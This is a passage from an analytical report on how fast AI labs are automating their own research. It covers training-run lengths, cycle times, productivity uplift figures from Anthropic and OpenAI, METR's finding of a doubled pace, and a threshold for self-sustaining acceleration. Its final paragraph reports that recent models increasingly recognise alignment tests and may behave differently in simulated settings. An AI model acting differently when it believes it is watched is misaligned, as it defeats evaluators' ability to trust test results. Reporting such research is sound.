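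The faster exponential could still be alarming. If each cycle took a week and improved capability by 10 per cent, capability would rise 142-fold in a year. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on what happens later. He suggests looking at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

### When a doubling takes less time than a training run

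Chan and colleagues forecast a smooth acceleration in which software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months it takes | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the pattern never stopped, software quality would become infinite after just under 19 months (4.5/0.24). But training time becomes a problem for the forecast long before then. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. A training run started at the beginning of the third doubling would still be unfinished when that doubling was supposed to end.

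The forecast could still hold if each new model brought several doublings at once. The last four doublings in the table take a little over three months together, so a single new model would have to bring a 16-fold improvement. The lab would also have to find all of these gains with only the old model's help, whereas in the smooth forecast each doubling helps with the next.

The modeller can also assume that training gets faster as the software improves. For a new model to arrive within the ninth doubling, its training would have to take less than about 15 days. Or the modeller can assume that many improvements, such as running the current model at lower cost, don't need a new training run.

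Training several models at once doesn't remove the delay. A lab could start a three-month run every month and finish one every month, but the runs would have to share the available chips. An idea that missed the start of one run would have to wait for the next one to start, and the model that used it would then take three months to train.

### The calendar of a cycle

The training run is only one part of the cycle. The stages below often overlap, so their durations don't simply add up.

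| Stage | Rough duration | Do better models shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and code | hours or days for a well-defined task | yes, especially the coding |
| Small experiments | varies widely | the setup and analysis, but not the computation itself |
| Pretraining | about three months, possibly longer | only if the lab uses efficiency gains to finish sooner |
| Post-training | days for light fine-tuning, longer for large runs | partly |
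| Tests before staff use the model | a day in one recent case | partly |
| Handover to staff and agents | can be immediate | little left to shorten |
| Uptake by staff | probably weeks | partly, if the model is easier to trust |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the early stages. It divides the work into deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were using agents more for every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

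Agents can also save researchers from waiting for a colleague's help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. In 2026, fewer people came, and one team stopped holding office hours.

People still cause delays. OpenAI says its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An agent that gets stuck in the evening may have to wait until morning for an answer.

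OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so AI agents can't account for the whole increase. Running more experiments at once may reduce the number of rounds a researcher needs without shortening each round.

The next step is pretraining, the long run in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Other models also played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for OpenAI. A model that spots a fault at night can save a lab days of wasted training, but it doesn't reduce the computation a successful run needs.

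In post-training, the lab turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning. Better models can help by supplying practice tasks, but they can also practise on longer tasks, which may take several hours per attempt. Post-training could therefore take longer as models improve, unless they also work faster.

### Why training runs have been getting longer

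So far, labs have mostly used their growing resources to train better models rather than to shorten training. *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025), an Epoch AI study of 38 large language models, found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Across a wider range of notable models since 2010, Epoch AI found growth of 1.2-fold a year.

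Emberson and Edelman expect this to stop because a very long run ties a lab to old technology. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives it more time to train, but a later start lets it use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *S* delivers an amount of effective training proportional to:

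*S* × *e*^(−*gS*)

The best length for a training run is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, while chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar. That makes *g* about 1.4 (ln 3 + ln 1.35) and the best length 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the trend in their data, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

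If the trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, the typical frontier training run in mid-2025 took about four and a half months. That is longer than Davidson's three months and would make the smooth forecast even harder to reconcile with how long training takes.

But by the same formula, labs would have a reason to shorten their runs if self-improvement takes off. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, *g* would be about 8.6 a year and the best length would fall to about six weeks. A lab that trained for longer would be using badly outdated methods. Labs have never worked under such conditions, so this only indicates the direction of the incentive.

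The formula is also disputed. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested an earlier version of Epoch AI's model and found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of its limits. Runs can stay below a limit for unrelated reasons, though, and the paper concluded that the data did not support the model and that two of its assumptions were false.

Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, a lab can make up the difference with more chips, as long as it can get them. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between a larger run and a shorter one.

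### Ways round the training run

A lab can avoid much of the wait by pretraining a base model once and then improving it through repeated post-training. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to improve later versions in roughly this way. The cycle is much shorter, but the gains may run out. Suppose the first round makes the model 30 per cent better, and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before. The model would never become more than about 1.7 times as good as at the start, however many rounds the lab completed. Such a loop could keep speeding up and still fail Ord's second condition, that capability must grow without limit.

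Changes to the harness, better prompts and more efficient ways to run the model can take effect even sooner. Davidson thinks such improvements and post-training could allow very fast acceleration without retraining from scratch. Ord expects the fastest of these loops to stop producing gains unless the model itself also improves.

A lab could also start training from an older model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The new model then doesn't have to relearn everything the old one already knows. This is easiest when both models have the same architecture. A radically different architecture may not be able to use the old weights, so the lab could save months on small improvements but still need a full training run for the largest ones.

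A lab can also make training more efficient. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of capability, the lab can either train a better model in the same time or train an equally good one in about half the time. The faster run is possible only if the lab can divide the work efficiently enough among its chips.

Davidson uses this choice to estimate how much retraining from scratch would slow the loop. Without retraining, his middle estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the lab also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the most dramatic forecasts more. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, the lab needs two with it.

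Chan and colleagues forecast that the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality, so each doubling of quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Allowing for retraining raises the 2.6 doublings to 3.6, and each doubling then takes about 82 per cent as long as the one before. The tenfold rise in growth would take roughly 23 months rather than 17. By the end, a training run that once took three months would have to finish in nine days.

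Davidson's second analysis, a set of simple simulations, produces much longer delays. The simulations begin when a lab has just trained the first AI that can do all of AI research. In most of them, algorithms initially double in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote in March 2025. The lab uses half of its computing power to find better algorithms and half for more training.

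| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

(The last row also starts from a faster pace, with software doubling every two weeks.)

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the acceleration take more than three times as long, because new training at first adds little to the 100 days of training the model has already had. The 20 per cent estimate instead assumes that labs gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. A lab that reached full automation suddenly, while its training runs still took three months, would wait much longer than one that had already shortened them.

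The simulations may be too favourable to acceleration. They let the lab add training to the existing model continuously, which is closer to starting from old weights than to retraining from scratch. They also have no minimum generation time, and by Ord's argument any minimum would rule out reaching infinity, the endpoint used in the table. Davidson presents the analysis as a rough research note and expects capabilities to reach some other limit first. The analysis makes a good case that retraining alone won't stop progress from accelerating, provided training can keep getting shorter.

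### From first use to public release

Labs rarely say when they start using a new model internally, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that staff got access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic announced the model and published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then only a limited group of partners could use it outside the company.

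Access to a new model doesn't immediately make a lab faster, because staff take time to trust it. The post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less supervision than they gave earlier models. In the first few weeks, some people claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself, but *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that those claims did not hold up.

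The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is weaker. OpenAI has charted how much AI its median researcher uses per day, valued at the prices it charges outside developers. The programmer Willison (2026) describes the figure as near zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June, then climbing steeply from late July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the steep climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as Astra.

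If Willison is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model for five or six weeks before its release on 3 September, much like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview. They would also have adopted it within about a month. The chart fits his guess but is weak evidence for it, because spending could also have risen if the new model cost more to run, researchers ran more agents at once, or existing tools had improved. From 7 August, OpenAI also let staff run Astra only in more secure research environments, which should have made a sudden surge in its use less likely.

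### Why release dates are a poor measure

A cycle ends when a lab's own researchers start using the new model, which can be much earlier than its public release. The time between public releases is easy to find, but it may therefore differ from the length of a cycle.

The wait between internal deployment and release can change from one model to the next, and when it does, the gap between releases differs from the gap between internal deployments. Suppose staff get one model in January and its successor in July. If the lab releases the first after six weeks and the second after twelve, the releases are about seven and a half months apart, although the cycle took six.

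OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes weeks of extra evaluations after the company first suspected that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. A later release date may therefore reflect a more dangerous model rather than a slower research cycle.

Counting releases can also give a misleading estimate of cycle time. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners without some of those safeguards. Counting both would count the same generation twice. A lab may also release a new version after a few weeks of extra post-training, or finish several overlapping training runs in quick succession. Its releases could then be a month apart even if each full cycle took half a year.

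Delays before release can also make the loop look slower than it is. In early 2025, Davidson put the gap between leading models at one to two years, although each took only about three months to train. Much of the remaining time presumably went to research, and some to preparing finished models for customers. Of that remaining time, only the research would have delayed the next model.

Ord suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The most useful dates would be when training began and when staff first used the model for research. Anthropic has given the date of first research use for Mythos Preview, but outsiders still have to guess that date for Astra from a spending chart.

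## How much each improved model speeds up the lab

A shorter cycle helps a lab only if each new model also makes the next one easier to build. Labs published many figures about this in 2026, but the figures measure four different things: the share of code that AI writes, the uplift on a single task, the uplift of a person, and the pace of the whole lab. (Uplift is how many times more someone gets done with AI than without it.)

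The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of working time it saves. For example, an engineer might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. If an AI agent then writes nine-tenths of her code and she writes the rest in 2 hours, the same work takes her 22 hours, assuming everything else still takes 20.

| Measure | Result | Calculation |
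|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90 per cent | |
| Uplift on coding | 10 times | 20/2 |
| Uplift of the engineer | 1.8 times | 40/22 |
| Research effort of the lab | 1.2 times | 1.8^(1/3) |

The last row assumes that everyone at the lab gets the same uplift, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that labour contributes a third of research effort, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. The lab could truthfully announce any of the four numbers, and the large ones are easiest to collect.

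### Code is easier to count than progress

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent figure covers only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

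Merged lines of code per engineer also grew. They stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many per day as in 2024. The value of the additional code depends on what it does. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of work and would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for four years, so the fixes were probably worth less to the lab than four years of work on its priorities.

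Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The amount of code produced also overstates progress outside the labs. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion a year by mid-2026, but the world's software is unlikely to be improving 14 times as fast.

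More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all agree. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

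OpenAI has published figures for how much its researchers use agents. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, compared with about $600 for the median researcher. These figures measure the resources that go into research, not the results. An agent that spends a night on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these numbers.

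### Tests of single tasks

In Anthropic's best-controlled test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The result is a measured running time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

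The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models with each other on the same code, or with people, is more informative. However, AI does best at work like this, where results can be checked quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the labs' recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

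Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

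With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so some of the improvement may be chance. The choice of moments also matters a great deal, because the researcher went wrong in all of them. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of those. If Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the bad moments and 20 per cent of the good ones, it would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the moments were bad. A model with this record could be valuable as a second opinion, but a lab would do worse if it let the model make all the decisions. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have been biased towards the kind of step Claude would take.

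Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The team measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

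The agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents worked 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, compared with about ten days for the two researchers, so the test doesn't compare equal amounts of work. It does suggest that a lab can buy a great deal of research for $18,000 when the agents have a reliable score to optimize. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it would have sped up the lab.

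### Who judges whether an agent succeeded

Everyday work is often not timed or scored, so the labs use AI to judge the results. A Claude judge rated Claude Code successful in 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. A session counted as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Some of this rise may have come from staff getting better, with practice, at choosing which tasks to hand over.

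OpenAI also used an AI classifier and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in, so its rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's. It also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published rates are too high if hard tasks were more often uncertain.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". The term covers well-defined tasks done under human direction, some of which would take a person a few days, but it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may get. Even among tasks of four to eight hours, people stepped in during most of the successful ones. Human interns also need help, so the name is reasonable, but a lab running thousands of these systems would need people to supervise them.

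Anthropic tried to rate all of its research in this way. As Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company published its figures in September. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most here:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
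- At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made these ratings.

The index measures how the work is divided, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months doesn't show how much faster the lab works. A lab could hand a task to Claude without finishing it any sooner. The step from AL3 to AL4 also depends on how closely people choose to watch. If a researcher stopped checking an agent's intermediate results, Claude might move up a level without becoming more capable.

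### How much more one person gets done

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes long-deferred repairs. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic finds the answer plausible but thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. It suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the wording or their own biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Comparing work with and without AI is also getting harder, because people who have stopped writing code themselves can only guess how long a job would take by hand. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months.

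METR had already raised similar problems in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

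Other surveys have produced lower numbers. In one that METR published in May 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey of Anthropic's researchers, who had a stronger model and unusually good reasons to learn to use it. In 2025 METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, but that study is now mainly useful as a starting point because it tested the tools of early 2025.

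Anthropic's index allows a rough check of the fourfold answer. Suppose its percentages are shares of the time that staff would need without AI, the 26 per cent led by Claude now takes no human time, and the last 10 per cent takes as long as ever. To be four times as productive, staff would have to finish the remaining 64 per cent in less than a quarter of the time it used to take. If it took half the time, they would be 2.4 times as productive. These ratings are for August. In February, shortly before the survey, Claude led far less of the work.

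### The pace of a whole lab

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gave outsiders their best view of a lab's overall pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own work on research probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports these figures and treats the result as alarming but unsurprising. The main measure was Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

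Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It also much weakened the argument, which a sceptic could make from the public models alone, that there had been a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that Anthropic published with the model) had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

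Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. A doubling on the ECI at one lab makes those odds look low, though it isn't the same event.

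Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, says that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the lab's research. He also noted METR's view that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

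It is possible to work out roughly what uplift per person these speeds would require. The table below assumes that:

- half of the earlier progress came from software and half from chips, as in Davidson and Houlden's forecast
- AI accounts for between half and all of the acceleration
- software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort
- labour contributes a third of that effort

| Overall pace | Speed-up of software due to AI | Uplift per person required |
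|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 2 times | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 27 times |
| 3 times | 3 to 5 times | 27 to 125 times |

The low end of METR's interval is close to what staff report about themselves, but the central estimate isn't. Perhaps AI not only saves labour but also helps the lab learn more from each chip, for instance by picking better experiments. Labour may also count for more than a third. If neither is true, more of the acceleration came from extra chips, or from a few good ideas people had, than METR believes.

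A lab that has doubled its pace may have made a one-time gain. thezvi calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Whether the loop can keep accelerating without more staff or chips depends on how much each further gain in capability speeds up research.

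### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how large that gain would have to be. They rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1

Here *r* is the returns to research, *u* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and *s* measures how many ECI points a lab gains from more efficient algorithms.

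The estimate of *r* comes from two growth rates. Training algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year. Research effort also grew about threefold, because staff and chips both roughly tripled. The ratio of the growth rates is ln 3/ln 3, so *r* is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *s* from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores across many models. The score rises by 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute, so *s* is 6.5.

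The condition then becomes 1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1, so *u* must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

Following one gain round the loop shows why. If a lab makes its algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, its next model scores about 0.62 points higher (6.5 × ln 1.1). At the threshold, that increase raises research effort by 10 per cent, which, with *r* at 1, is just enough to produce another 10 per cent gain in efficiency. If each point raised research effort by less, each efficiency gain would be smaller than the last.

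Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate *u*, Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates. When Anthropic launched Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point would have added about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) = 1.09). To reach the threshold, research effort would have needed to grow nearly twelvefold (*e*^(16/6.5)).

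If each point of model improvement speeds up the lab by 9 per cent, each gain leads to a further gain a little over half as large (0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A lab well below that threshold can still double its pace if it keeps adding staff and chips.

### Why 9 per cent is probably too high

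The fourfold uplift is the staff's own estimate, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. If the uplift were in METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times, each point would have added only 2 to 4 per cent.

The calculation also treats a person's uplift as if it were a rise in the whole lab's research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the rise in research effort is usually smaller, because labour is only one input to research. If labour contributes a third, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), and each point adds about 3 per cent.

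The comparison also mixes two models, since staff answered about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point was even smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *u* without asking anyone about productivity. They treat a lab's AI workforce as the computing power it runs on, multiplied by a bonus for capability. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer suggest that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If labs spend their money efficiently, *u* is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes on running AI researchers. For *u* to reach 0.15, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on them if the figure is 30 per cent, and practically all of it if the figure is 15 per cent. The range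 comes from comparing separate studies that used different tasks and older models, so it may be badly out of date.

### Why the loop may be closer than the average suggests

The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful help to an everyday tool. If the first 8 of the 16 points made staff only 1.3 times as productive, and the last 8 brought the total to 4 times, each of the recent points would have added about 15 per cent ((4/1.3)^(1/8) = 1.15), which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

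The threshold itself is no firmer than the 9 per cent. It moves a long way if a different estimate of algorithmic progress is used, even with everything else unchanged:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (*r*) | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach's team, small training runs) | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach's team, frontier runs) | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
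| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and others, 2025) | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10 times (Ho, 2026) | 2.10 | 7 per cent |

The last two rows cover everything that makes a model better for the same computing power, while the others cover only pretraining. Since labs now get much of their progress from post-training, the broader estimates may describe the loop better. In the bottom row, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough to accelerate the loop.

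The growth of research effort is uncertain too, mainly because labs don't publish what they spend on running AI researchers. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run them grew 100-fold in six months. If spending on AI researchers made up a tenth of a lab's research budget and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, research effort would grow more than fourfold instead of threefold. Unless algorithms also improved faster, *r* would fall to 0.76 and the threshold would rise to about 20 per cent.

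The 6.5-point figure assumes that better algorithms are as good as more chips. Gundlach's experiments suggest that some algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might gain fewer points. If it gained half as many, the threshold would double to about 31 per cent.

For these reasons, the calculation can't reliably show whether the loop is just above or just below the threshold. It is better at ruling out extremes. An uplift of 1.4 times would leave the loop far below self-sustaining acceleration in every row of the table. If research effort really rose fourfold, whether the loop crossed the threshold would depend on numbers that only the labs could find out.

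### What the labs could publish

CSET found that the public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from companies. The labs also choose what to count, and so far they have mostly counted code, agents and tasks.

The most useful single number would be how much more people get done when they move to a slightly better model, because *u* depends on this gain. In existing surveys, people instead compare working with AI to working without it. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which a lab would give a new model to half of its research teams a few weeks before the others and compare what they achieve. The lab would lose some speed, and a few weeks might be too short to measure research rather than coding, but engineers would not have to imagine doing their jobs without AI.

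Besides the figures on experiments and AI researchers that they want from the labs, they would like to see:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, including the part used for post-training, which would show how fast algorithms are really improving
- total research spending per year, and the shares that go on staff and data
- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior people
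- the share of technical advances that AI produced

The last item would measure the loop most directly, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves credit when a person and an agent worked on it together.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and recommend using them together, because none tracks automation perfectly. Companies could fairly easily report their headcount, how they divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more effort, but it could show whether hours saved on coding go into better experiments or into checking what the agents wrote.

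They also suggest surveys and tests that compare safety research with capabilities research, since AI may speed up one more than the other. Outside organisations could estimate the labs' headcount and computing power from public sources and give them surveys and time-tracking software.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of a budget spent on staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that labs report the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

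## Whether testing inside the lab can replace use outside it

A lab relies on its own staff and tests to measure how much a new model speeds up research and to decide what the next model should do better. If the staff and tests are good enough, the lab can keep improving its models without waiting for customers. But if some of a model's faults appear only when customers use it, the lab can't fix them before then, however fast its agents work.

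### What a lab learns from its own staff

Staff who use their own company's product can report a fault within hours. If a coding agent ruins a researcher's experiment in the morning, she can show the result to the agent's developers that afternoon. They can read a log of everything the agent did and ask her what she wanted instead. At an AI lab, she may know how to fix the fault herself. A customer with the same problem might send a one-line complaint or cancel, and a bank or hospital would rarely let the lab see the files involved.

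Google has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, to improve its own systems. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that the agent made a key kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. It also found a better way to schedule work on Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power. Google could check that both changes worked without involving customers, by timing the kernel and measuring the computing power recovered. The faster kernel also helps to train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, though the effect may be small. If the kernel took a tenth of the training time, training would finish only about 2 per cent sooner.

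Complete logs let a company study how people use an agent without relying on their memories. OpenAI did this while testing GPT-5.3-Codex. A study in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on how much the agent raised their productivity.

Staff can still disagree about how useful a model is. METR (2026) cites an Anthropic survey in which four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness.

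### What the staff do not see

People at an AI lab mostly write code, run experiments and do office work. Their agent may handle the lab's own code well but fail on a hospital's 30-year-old billing system. The lab can hire nurses and accountants to test its models, but it has to know which jobs and systems to test them on. Customers bring tasks that nobody at the lab would have thought of.

A lab may also have too few staff to find rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 100,000 sessions. If 2,000 employees each start five sessions a day, the lab will see this about once every ten days. A million customers who use the agent equally often would see it 50 times a day. A lab could match that volume by having agents run millions of test sessions, but that helps only if the tests include the circumstances in which the failure happens.

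The lab could also simulate customers and their offices. However, METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a simulated office may not behave there as it would in a real one.

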